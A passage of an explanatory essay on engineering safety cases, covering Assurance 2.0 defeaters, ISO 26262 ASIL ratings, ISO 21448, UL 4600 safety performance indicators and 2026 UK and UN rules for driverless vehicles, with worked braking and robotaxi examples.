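Bloomfield and Rushby introduced Assurance 2.0 in 2020 and have developed it since. They keep the positive argument of an ordinary safety case but want engineers to challenge it with defeaters as they write it. Assurance 2.0 is linked to the defence standards through Bloomfield, whose firm had drafted safety case requirements for them, but its treatment of defeaters owes more to philosophy and to the work at Carnegie Mellon.

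The goal is what philosophers call indefeasible justification, which means the engineers must have considered the credible doubts about the argument and be confident that no new information would change the decision. This is demanding because nobody can list everything they have failed to think of. In practice, the engineers may leave some doubts open if they record them and can show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

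Assurance 2.0 also limits the kinds of step an argument may contain. An engineer can, for example, divide a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, or replace a claim with one that is equivalent in the circumstances. Each step should have a "side-claim" stating the conditions under which it works. Wherever possible, the sub-claims and side-claim, if true, should guarantee that the main claim is true.

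In the fire example, the contractor would have to write down that the insulation does not absorb fuel and that nothing else in the bay can ignite it. With those conditions added, the conclusion follows. A reviewer can now find the claim about absorption in writing and a laboratory can test it, so the reviewer no longer has to spot a weakness in an unexplained step. But somebody still has to think of the right conditions, and a team that has never considered absorption may leave that one out.

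Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspector with the mirror reports complete insulation 95% of the time when it is complete, but also 60% of the time when it has a gap underneath. If the contractor was initially 50% confident that the insulation was complete, a good report should raise that confidence to only about 61%, which is 0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.60. If the camera also shows complete insulation 95% of the time when it is complete, but only 5% of the time when it has a gap, a good result should raise the contractor's confidence from 50% to 95%.

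Both inspections produce a signed record that the insulation is complete, so they would look much the same in a folder of evidence. The phrase "capable of detecting counter-evidence" in Issue 8 can also be read as a matter of degree, since the mirror inspection has only a slight ability to detect a gap. Issue 8 does not require the contractor to calculate anything of this kind, and in most projects the percentages would be guesses.

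### Does any of this help reviewers?

People have tested these methods much less than they have discussed them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by NASA researchers, examined proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. The researchers knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. The people who proposed a technique usually offered an example in which it gave a plausible answer, but seldom ran a controlled experiment or checked it against past projects. The researchers also found cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers.

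An example chosen by the inventor of a method is weak evidence for it, for the reason Leveson gives about safety cases. A better test would plant known flaws in several safety arguments, such as reliance on an inspection that could not have detected a gap. One group of reviewers would list defeaters, and another would review the same arguments in its usual way. Researchers could then compare how many planted flaws each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. It is reasonable to think that looking for defeaters helps, but without such results nobody can say how much.

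Language models may make defeaters easier to find. In 2024, Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and Cohen proposed CoDefeater, a process in which a model suggests defeaters for a safety argument. In first trials on two systems, models found defeaters that experts already knew of and plausible new ones. Two systems are too few to show how often a model would miss a serious flaw, although today's models are much stronger than those of 2024.

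A model can also produce plausible doubts faster than engineers can investigate them. If it raises 200 doubts about the fuel bay and only one concerns the soaked insulation, a tired reviewer may dismiss that one with the rest. The fatal hazard was already on the Nimrod team's list of open hazards, but the team needed somebody to take it seriously.

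## How did the safety case enter automotive functional safety?

Defence contractors write safety cases for a customer that can refuse the equipment, and air traffic providers write them for their regulator, but car companies had no formal duty to write one before 2011. As Palin, Ward and colleagues (2011) explained in *ISO 26262 safety cases*, a car's safety case was implicit and consisted of its compliance with a large body of national and international rules.

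In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, a functional safety standard that requires a safety case. Functional safety covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a car's brakes coming on by themselves. Work on the standard began in Germany and took eleven years, according to *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework*, the doctoral thesis of Jaguar Land Rover engineer Rivett (2018). The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers all mass-produced road vehicles except mopeds.

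When Rivett wrote, no law required companies to follow ISO 26262. They followed it as best practice, which could help their defence if an injured customer sued. A regulator might therefore never read the safety case. Its more likely readers were an assessor and, if a supplier had written it, the car company buying the system.

### From malfunction to safety goal

Engineers working to ISO 26262 start with an "item", a system that performs a vehicle function such as braking. They list the hazards its malfunctions could cause and the situations in which these could occur, and call each combination a hazardous event. They then rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, which is how often the vehicle is in that situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, which is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm, runs from C0 to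 C3 (difficult or impossible).

Engineers rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). The defence guidance likewise bases the amount of evidence on the risk without safeguards.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. For every event with an ASIL, the company sets a safety goal, such as preventing the brakes from coming on without a command. Engineers then derive more detailed requirements from the goal, first for the vehicle's systems and eventually for individual pieces of hardware and software, and these requirements inherit the goal's ASIL. Events that need no ASIL receive the label QM, for "quality management", because the industry's ordinary quality procedures should be enough.

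The company also has to produce a safety case and have its work checked. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013) describes two of the checks. A functional safety audit examines whether the company followed the required processes, while a functional safety assessment judges whether the item itself is safe. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the assessor must be. At ASIL D, the assessor must come from outside the department that did the work.

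### Two braking faults

The standard has a table for finding the ASIL, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any class number is zero, the event has no ASIL.

Suppose a fault makes a car brake at full force at 110 km/h on a motorway. A collision from behind could kill people in either car, so the severity is S3. Many people spend much of their driving time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The driver cannot release the brakes, and the driver behind may have less than two seconds to react, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

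A milder fault might slow the car gently for about a second. The exposure is still E4, but nearly every following driver could cope, so the controllability is C1. If a driver failed to react, the cars would probably collide at a lower relative speed, so S2 is a reasonable severity. The three numbers add up to 7, which gives ASIL A.

Adding the numbers works because the classes form a roughly logarithmic scale. E4 is for situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, E3 for 1% to 10%, and E2 for less than 1%. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and C2 that at least 90% could. Moving up a class therefore means roughly ten times the probability, and adding classes is a crude way of multiplying probabilities. A fault that could kill somebody may have no ASIL if the situation is very rare (E1) and most drivers could cope (C2), because the total is only 6.

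The ratings also depend on judgement. An engineer who thinks that only 95% of drivers could cope with the gentle braking would choose C2, and the ASIL would rise to B. Rivett warned that such judgements could produce different ratings for similar systems, but reported that this mostly did not happen in practice. Shared guidance may help engineers rate systems consistently. The German car industry association has used statistics to draw up a catalogue of exposure ratings, and the engineering society SAE publishes example ratings for systems that control a vehicle's motion, in *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018).

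Engineers also use the ratings for driverless vehicles. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies them to eight hazards of vehicles that drive themselves around a depot at up to 25 mph. It rates each hazard at two speeds, with and without restrictions on where pedestrians can walk. Controllability is harder to judge here because it depends largely on whether a pedestrian can get out of the way.

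### What changes with the ASIL

Much of ISO 26262 consists of tables of methods. For each ASIL, a table marks a method "++" if ISO highly recommends it, "+" if ISO recommends it, and "o" if ISO makes no recommendation for or against it. The tables for software testing, for example, include three measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise a program.

| | Sudden full braking | Brief, gentle braking |
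|---|---|---|
| Severity, exposure, controllability | S3, E4, C3 | S2, E4, C1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |
| ASIL | D | A |
| Tests run every statement | + | ++ |
| Tests take every branch | ++ | + |
| Tests show that each condition affects the result | ++ | + |

Suppose the software should brake hard only if the radar and the camera both report an obstacle, but a programmer has written "or" instead of "and". The team can take every branch with two tests, one in which both sensors report an obstacle and one in which neither does. The faulty program passes both. To show that each condition affects the result, the team also has to run a test in which only the radar reports an obstacle and another in which only the camera does. In either of those tests, the car would brake when it should not. Running every statement has a lower mark at ASIL D because tests that take every branch also run every statement.

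A company can lower the ASIL of individual components by giving the same job to two sufficiently independent ones. For instance, an ASIL D requirement may become two ASIL B requirements, one for each of two controllers, but the functional safety assessment still has to meet the standard for ASIL D. The air traffic rules similarly let a separate channel lower an Assurance Evidence Level.

Under Def Stan 00-56, a contractor would have to argue that its tests of the braking software were commensurate with the risk. A brake supplier using ISO 26262 can look up what it should do and agree on it with the car company at the start. This is a considerable advantage in an industry where, as Birch and colleagues note, projects run on tight margins and schedules.

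The tables mostly cover how engineers should work, but careful work can still produce a dangerous system. Habli and colleagues described a "large inductive gap" of this kind in *Software safety*, a year before ISO 26262 appeared. They thought an explicit argument about the product could narrow the gap by showing how the evidence provided assurance that matched the required integrity.

Rivett considered ISO 26262 more prescriptive than the civil aviation standards, but noted that companies have a lot of discretion over which methods to use and which hardware failure rates to aim for. The standard also has no explicit criteria for judging whether a safety goal is good enough. An assessor can check the choice of test methods against a table, but needs some other reason to believe that the safety goal is the right one.

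### An argument or an index?

The 2011 edition calls a safety case an argument that the item's safety requirements are "complete and satisfied by evidence" from the company's development work. The defence standard requires the argument to show that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The two definitions may be nearly equivalent if the company argues carefully that its requirements cover every hazard. If it takes the requirements for granted, the automotive safety case shows only that the product meets its specification.

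Another clause makes the safety case sound more like a collection of documents. It recommends that the safety case "progressively compile the work products", meaning the plans, analyses and test reports that engineers produce along the way. A company could satisfy this with an index of documents.

A contributor to the System Safety mailing list rejected that reading in February 2014, in the thread *Safety Case Standards and Experience*. They said the definition is part of the mandatory text, so a company that has not written an argument does not comply. They also quoted Part 10, the standard's guidance volume, which says that a safety case requires a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument". Bridal (2014), a functional safety specialist at Volvo Group Trucks Technology, agreed in the same thread that Part 10 made the purpose very clear, although it came out a year after the other parts.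 He added that a complete safety case would have to cover dangers other than electrical and electronic malfunctions.

In practice, many companies produced something closer to an index of documents. Birch and colleagues, most of whom worked for car companies, suppliers or engineering consultancies, reported that early assessments relied entirely on work products and processes. Assessors searched through documents and then asked engineers why they thought the system was safe. Often, the engineers had written down neither their reasons nor their assumptions, and nobody had checked the assumptions.

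Every system that complies with ISO 26262 shares the same general safety argument, in which meeting the detailed requirements achieves the safety goals, and achieving the goals makes the risk reasonable. Birch and colleagues saw little value in writing this out again for each product. They had seen bulky safety cases that did little more than restate the standard's requirements, and they wanted companies to concentrate on the reasoning specific to the product.

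Their example is an electric car that might accelerate by itself while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. They rate this S2, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. To meet this goal, the car has two independent sensors on the accelerator pedal, and its electronics check at each stage that the motor is getting only the power the driver requested. If the electronics find an error, they limit the motor's output.

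A test can show that the car stays within the limit, but somebody also has to explain why 1.5 m/s² for one second is safe. In that second, the car would gain 5.4 km/h and travel about 0.75 m further than the driver intended. Birch and colleagues argue that the driver could still stop before hitting a pedestrian, so the event would be controllable and would no longer need an ASIL. They say companies did not usually write down reasons like this. Without a written reason, an assessor who disagreed would have had nothing specific to dispute.

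Birch and colleagues, several of whom had a professional interest in safety arguments, give one worked example and do not count how many safety cases had these faults. But they were describing the shortcomings of their own industry, and Kelly had made a similar complaint about other industries ten years earlier.

In *Industrial Experiences of Building a Safety Case in Compliance with ISO 26262*, Dardar, Gallina and colleagues also read the standard as requiring an argument. They wrote the paper with the truck maker Scania before the standard covered heavy trucks. Rivett explains that guidance from MISRA, a British motor industry body, divides the claims in a safety argument into four types. For the electric car, one type of claim would be that the acceleration limit is right, and another that the car stays within it. The other two types concern the people, tools and processes used in the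 work, and the organisation responsible for it.

More recently, *What auditors look for in an ISO 26262 safety case*, by the engineering company LHPES, states that assessors now examine the argument before the evidence. It lists three common failings: a mass of evidence that hides unfinished claims, evidence that supports a slightly different claim from the one in the argument, and a safety case that nobody updates once production begins. LHPES sells services in this field, so its account is weaker evidence than a survey of assessors would be.

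### The 2018 edition

ISO lists "objective oriented confirmation measures", a group of checks that includes the functional safety assessment, among the main changes in the second edition. The new edition defines an assessment as an examination of whether an item achieves the objectives of ISO 26262. An assessor who finds every expected document therefore still has to decide whether the objectives were achieved. This should make an index of documents less acceptable, although a hurried assessor could tick off objectives as easily as documents.

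The 2018 edition also gives companies more freedom with the tables of methods if they justify their choices with small safety arguments. A company may replace a recommended method with one that is not in the table if it explains why the replacement meets the requirement. If it can justify its selection as a whole, it does not have to explain each method it leaves out.

ISO also added a clause that requires companies to have processes for resolving safety anomalies. An anomaly is a condition that differs from what engineers expected, such as a test car braking for no apparent reason. Like the 2007 defence standard's clause on in-service data, it covers problems that somebody has already noticed. Fault injection, one of the recommended test methods, is closer to a search for counter-evidence, because engineers deliberately introduce a fault to test whether the safeguards can handle it.

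The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO has decided to revise it. The catalogue entry for the part on safety management, which contains the safety case clause, gives February 2026 as the completion date for that stage.

### Where the safety case came from

ISO calls ISO 26262 an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control systems. Much of its content comes from that standard, including the integrity levels, the tables of recommended methods and the functional safety assessment. Rivett points out, however, that a safety integrity level in IEC 61508 limits the probability of a dangerous failure, whereas an ASIL does not require any particular figure. The ratings for severity, exposure and controllability have another precedent in an earlier code of practice for driver assistance systems, which used essentially the same scheme.

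However, IEC 61508 does not require a safety case, so the committee must have taken the idea from somewhere else. One possible source is EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. Its 2003 edition requires a safety case, defined as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. The 2011 automotive definition also concerns safety requirements, so it is closer to the railway definition than to the defence one. According to Rivett, the railway standards also derive from IEC 61508, which would have made them an obvious place for the car industry to look. But this is only a resemblance, and a committee that started from IEC 61508 could have defined the safety case in terms of requirements independently.

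The evidence for a British source is better, at least for the guidance in Part 10. Kelly's 2003 paper on safety case management had already used the phrase "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" to describe a safety case. Part 10 uses the same three adjectives in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Def Stan 00-56 uses "compelling, comprehensible and valid", so Part 10 appears to draw on York's work and not on the defence standard's wording.

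York researchers were also working with British car companies before ISO 26262 came out. In 2010, Habli, Ibarra, Rivett and colleagues described part of a safety case for an air suspension system in *Model-Based Assurance for Justifying Automotive Functional Safety*. Habli and Rivett then wrote the 2011 paper with Palin and Ward, and the 2013 paper with Birch. These papers show that people from the British safety case tradition helped the industry interpret ISO 26262, but not who wrote the clause that requires a safety case.

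There is little sign that Def Stan 00-56 directly influenced ISO 26262. The paper by Birch and colleagues cites 12 sources, including Bishop and Bloomfield's 1998 method, a version of Kelly's safety case paper and the GSN standard, but not Def Stan 00-56. ISO lists only other parts of ISO 26262 as essential for using the management part, although such a list would not normally credit the source of an idea. On this evidence, ISO 26262 took its graded methods from IEC 61508 and its guidance on safety arguments at least partly from York, whose ideas were in print before 2004. The clearest direct link is in the defence guidance, which now lists ISO 26262 among the civil standards a contractor can use.

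### When nothing has malfunctioned

A car may brake fully on the motorway because its radar has mistaken a steel bridge for a stationary truck. The danger is the same as if its brake controller had failed, but every component has worked as designed. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a company could follow it and still sell this car.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", deals with such cases. ISO (2022) published it as a full standard, replacing a preliminary specification from 2019. The new version covers all levels of driving automation and has a clause on safety once customers are using the function, when drivers may come across bridges that the engineers never tested.

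Companies rate these hazards for severity, exposure and controllability, as they would under ISO 26262, but they also need an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) shows how a company can do this with probabilities. The probability of a hazardous scenario is the probability of a situation where the behaviour would be dangerous, multiplied by the probability of the behaviour in that situation.

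Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company will accept one hazardous false braking per 10 million km of motorway driving. False braking is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind, which is true for one kilometre in ten. The car may therefore brake falsely at most once per million kilometres driven with a vehicle close behind. By the calculation used for the radar processor, the company would need 3 million such kilometres without a false braking to be 95% confident of meeting this limit, or about 30 million km of motorway driving in total. Few companies could repeat that after each software update, so they would have to combine road tests with simulation and analysis, and argue that the combination was good enough.

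*Risk Management Core* (2023) found that ISO 21448 mostly refers to the older ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, while UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers risk assessment explicitly.

Two newer documents extend the approach to AI and to automated driving as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and calls for an assurance argument that they are safe enough for their role in the vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of systems that can drive without constant human supervision. Both rank below a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", as ISO 21448 was in 2019, and ISO/TS 5083 is a "technical specification". ISO normally withdraws a publicly available specification within six years or converts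 it into another type of document, so ISO/PAS 8800 will probably need a successor by the end of 2030.

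## What does UL 4600 ask of the maker of an autonomous product?

ISO 26262 grades a fault partly by whether the driver could cope with it, which is hard to apply to a car without a driver. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit organisation that writes safety standards, published it in April 2020, and the current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). A company that follows the standard has to write a safety case covering essentially everything that affects the product's safety.

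### Why UL left the design open

The idea for UL 4600 came from an event that UL held in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL developed the standard with the company Edge Case Research. The main technical author was Philip Koopman, the company's chief technology officer, who also taught at Carnegie Mellon University.

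Nobody had yet put a self-driving car on the mass market, and companies disagreed about which sensors to use and how to test them. If UL had required lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, the rule might have been out of date within a few years. Koopman therefore wanted to let companies choose how to make a vehicle safe while prescribing how they described its safety. "We're standardizing the safety case," he said. Penny and colleagues had reasoned similarly about air traffic software in 2001. Koopman himself drew a comparison with medical devices, where a standard for infusion pumps helps manufacturers avoid overlooking a hazard.

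Public roads also produce more situations than engineers can list. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, are concerned about hazards that are individually very rare but extremely numerous. Suppose there are 1,000 such hazards and a car meets each once in 100 million miles. A company might never see a given hazard during testing, yet its cars will meet one of the 1,000 about every 100,000 miles. ISO 21448, the car standard for dangers that involve no malfunction, assumes that a company can find enough of these hazards before release, but Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible. UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty when the first cars enter service, and requires the company to keep looking for hazards afterwards.

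### Everything the car depends on

UL calls the subject of the safety case the "item", because a vehicle's safety may depend on things outside it. For a robotaxi, these might include the mobile network and the people who clean the sensors. Koopman and Widen mention an incident in San Francisco in which a concert overloaded the phone network and robotaxis stopped on streets some distance away. A safety case that covered only the brakes, sensors and software might not have addressed this risk.

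The safety case also has to cover the item's whole life, including maintenance and software updates. It does not have to show that a human driver would be alert enough to take over. UL required a security plan but left most of cybersecurity out of the standard.

Companies using ISO 26262 tend to deal with hazards one at a time. UL 4600 requires the risk of the whole item to be acceptable, and it highly recommends adding up the separate risks. For example, if a car has 200 hazards and each would cause one death in 10 billion miles, each looks negligible, but together they would cause one death in 50 million miles. That is worse than the record of American drivers, which is a little over one death per 100 million miles.

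### Prompts and pitfalls

The first edition had 281 pages, mostly because of its lists of "prompt elements", which are topics the safety case should address. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on a newly surfaced black road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the grades for these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended, with a separate label for pitfalls.

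A mandatory prompt belongs in every safety case, while a recommended one is closer to advice. Koopman confirms in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that a company may leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle. For example, a delivery vehicle with no seats needs no argument about seat belts. The company should still write down its reason, because an assessor will check whether the safety case is complete. If the company later adds a seat for an attendant, its engineers can see that the reason no longer holds.

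UL does not consider the lists exhaustive and expects companies to add their own topics. It describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for a good safety case.

The pitfalls are mistakes to avoid. Koopman had been collecting faulty safety arguments before the standard came out. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) drew lessons from good and bad arguments they had seen, mostly about self-driving vehicles. One mistake is to test repaired software only on the simulated scenes that exposed its faults. Suppose engineers run a car's software through 500 simulated street scenes, fix whatever goes wrong, and repeat until it passes them all. Kane and colleagues point out that this removes only the faults those scenes can reveal. The software might still fail in a slightly different scene, so the engineers need new scenes to test the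 repaired version.

Companies can mostly choose their own evidence, but some clauses set a minimum. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the public draft of UL 4600. A company that claims its car perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least the rates at which the car misses real objects and detects objects that are not there. The company can add other relevant measures.

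### Who checks the safety case?

The company's own experts assess the technical content of the safety case. An independent assessor then audits it, mainly to check that it is complete and that its claims are traceable to evidence. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm such as Lloyd's Register.

The most independent person involved therefore does not have to judge the hardest technical questions. The people who do judge them work for the development team and may have spent years on the product, so Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies strongly. This arrangement is much weaker than the independent checks in the nuclear industry.

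The assessor reports how far the company has met the requirements, without revealing what is in the safety case. The company receives no certificate and does not have to tell anyone that it complies. According to Koopman, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

### Finding out that a claim is false

Even a careful team will get some things wrong, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false. For example, how smoothly a car takes corners is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it and the company has set a threshold.

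Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others give early warning, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. A company must not rely only on the first kind, because it would then find faults only after an accident.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi company claims its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop. Each car has a camera and a lidar, and only one of them has to detect a pedestrian. In tests on recorded journeys, each sensor missed no more than 1 pedestrian in 100. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 10,000 encounters, a rate the company considers acceptable.

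The company attaches three indicators to this argument. The camera and the lidar may each miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and the car as a whole may detect a pedestrian too late in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. Koopman (2021) suggests similar indicators for claims about pedestrians, including how often a car enters the buffer zone around them.

In the first month, the cars encounter 200,000 pedestrians. The camera misses 1,600 of them (0.8%) and the lidar misses 1,400 (0.7%), both within the sensors' limits. If the sensors failed independently at these rates, they would both miss the same pedestrian about 11 times. But the cars detect 46 pedestrians too late, and the limit for this many encounters is 20. Nobody has been hurt, but the claim is false, because the excess is too large to be chance.

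Engineers look through the recordings and find that 31 of the 46 people were road workers in yellow jackets, standing behind barriers. The camera software had been trained on too few images of people in yellow, a weakness that Koopman and Widen also use as an example. The barriers hid much of each worker from the lidar. As a result, the sensors tended to fail together at roadworks, and the company had been wrong to treat their failures as independent.

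Ratiu and colleagues divide the response into changes to operations, the system and the safety case. The company can immediately keep its cars away from roadworks. It can then retrain the camera software with more pictures of people in yellow, and check that the new version still detects everybody else. It also has to correct the argument about independence and should add an indicator for road workers. Under UL 4600, the company must record which version of the system produced each set of data. Otherwise, engineers might use the old software's results to support claims about the new one.

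For rarer events, a single incident may not show that a claim is false. Koopman and Kane give the example of a fleet that is allowed one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. If the true rate equals that limit, the fleet has an 18% chance of at least one incident in its first 20 million km, but less than a 2% chance of two or more. The company should investigate the first incident, but only a second would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

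Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for Volkswagen companies, also examined how the indicators themselves can fail. A large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all, and a claim can be false even though its indicator looks normal. A warning may also come too late to prevent an accident. They propose monitoring the indicators as well. In the robotaxi example, the overall indicator crossed its limit while both sensor indicators looked fine, so the company should have realised it needed better indicators for the sensors.

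Some evidence suggests that simple early warnings work. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reports tests of two of them on American driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are good scores, but the drivers were human, and a driverless car may crash for different reasons. Normal driving is also so much more common than crashing that an indicator with these scores could raise many false alarms.

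### Could a company just drive the miles?

Driving the cars until their record proves they are safe would take too long to replace most of this work. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than American drivers manage. By the calculation used for the radar processor, the cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would take nearly 14 years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 470 million miles.

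It takes even longer to show that the cars are slightly safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and the cars' true rate is 20% lower. Over 5.4 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance, so a difference of 11 is barely enough for 95% confidence. The 100 cars would need nearly 250 years to drive that far.

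A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars could drive 300 million miles in less than six months, but the company needs a reason to think the cars are safe before it puts them on the road. Software updates make the problem worse, because the company has to justify counting miles driven by an older version. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* similarly argues that the limited flying airliners do before certification adds almost no confidence to a claim that accidents happen no more than once in a billion hours.

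Counting deaths also misses some kinds of danger. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and in many of them the cars got in the way of emergency crews. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody had definitively shown that this harmed anyone, but a fire engine stuck behind a stationary robotaxi may arrive too late. Road miles are still useful evidence for some claims, such as claims about how often a car brakes for no reason, because those events are common enough to measure.

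### What UL 4600 took from the defence standard

UL 4600 clearly takes its definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56. It repeats the defence standard's wording, including "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and Koopman and Widen name 00-56 as the source. Koopman was the main technical author of UL 4600, so he was in a good position to know. He and Widen cite Issue 7, from 2017, but the wording probably goes back to 2004. This is much better evidence that one standard drew on another than the resemblances between 00-56 and the air traffic or car standards.

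In UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the definition of a safety case has "comprehensive" in place of "comprehensible". This changes the meaning, because a long safety case may well cover everything without being easy to understand.

The search for counter-evidence appears mainly in the indicators, and Ratiu and colleagues call the data they collect "counter-evidence". The origin of this part is less certain. Koopman may have read about the idea in Issue 7 of the defence standard, which probably recommended looking for counter-evidence. But aviation seems a more likely source for the indicators, because Koopman and Kane note that it already used the term "safety performance indicator" for measurements made during operations. They broadened the term to include technical and design measurements.

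UL 4600 puts less emphasis on evidence in proportion to risk. A prompt has the same grade for a slow delivery vehicle as for a 40-tonne truck, so its grade does not rise with risk as an ASIL does. A company can still consider risk when it sets the limits for its indicators. It can also grade individual components with ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882, which are both compatible with UL 4600.

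Koopman now thinks the borrowed definition does not suit driverless cars. It requires a system to be safe "in a given environment", which works when a pilot can decide not to fly into a storm. But a driverless car has to detect for itself when it has left the conditions it was designed for, such as when heavy rain falls despite a sunny forecast. In 2024, Koopman and Widen proposed removing the environment from the definition. Their version would require the system to meet a comprehensive set of "safety constraints", which could include traffic law and limits on the risk to particular groups, such as pedestrians.

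### Users and objections

The UL panel that voted to approve the standard had 31 experts, including people from Uber, Aurora, Intel, Nissan, an insurance company and the US Department of Transportation. Uber had published its own safety case framework in July 2019. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as goal-based and explicitly non-prescriptive, but this does not mean Waymo follows it. Because companies can comply without announcing it, outsiders cannot tell how many do.

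One objection to UL 4600 is the amount of work it requires. Koopman replies that a company has to address only what matters for its own vehicle, and that the long lists help it avoid missing something. The company still has to read the lists, decide what applies, and maintain its indicators for as long as the vehicles are in service. UL also expected to revise the standard every year or two, although companies can keep using an older version for a reasonable period.

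Assessments may also vary in quality. One company could claim conformance after a review by Lloyd's Register, and another after a review by one of its own employees. Koopman and Widen warn that companies interested mainly in compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in the cheapest way.

The most serious objection to UL 4600 is that it sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A product is "safe" if its risk is acceptable as defined in its own safety case. In the robotaxi example, the company could have allowed one late detection in 1,000 encounters instead of one in 10,000. The 46 late detections would then have been well within the limit of 200, but the road workers would have been in just as much danger.

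Under Def Stan 00-56, the Ministry of Defence can refuse to accept a contractor's safety case. Nobody has that power under UL 4600 unless a customer or a government takes it on.

### The law in 2026

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles and requires it to publish a statement of safety principles, aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations, so what a manufacturer must put in a safety case also depends on those regulations.

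The advice behind the British approach came partly from people in the safety case tradition. The University of York helped write HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a report for the Department for Transport about low-speed automated vehicles. The report advised against prescriptive approval, partly because the technology was changing quickly.

The United Nations rules explicitly require a safety case. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One set, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, including the UK. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, can also be used by countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

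Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected the new rules to take effect sooner, within about a month.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case that used claims, arguments and evidence to show that the driving system met the regulation's requirements and was free from unreasonable risk. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the safety case must cover the entire driving task. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find.

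According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules relied more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules do set a general benchmark that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This gives regulators more to judge a system against than UL 4600 does, and Regulation 185 requires the company to convince an outside authority. But the authority still has to decide how often a competent human would fail to notice a road worker.

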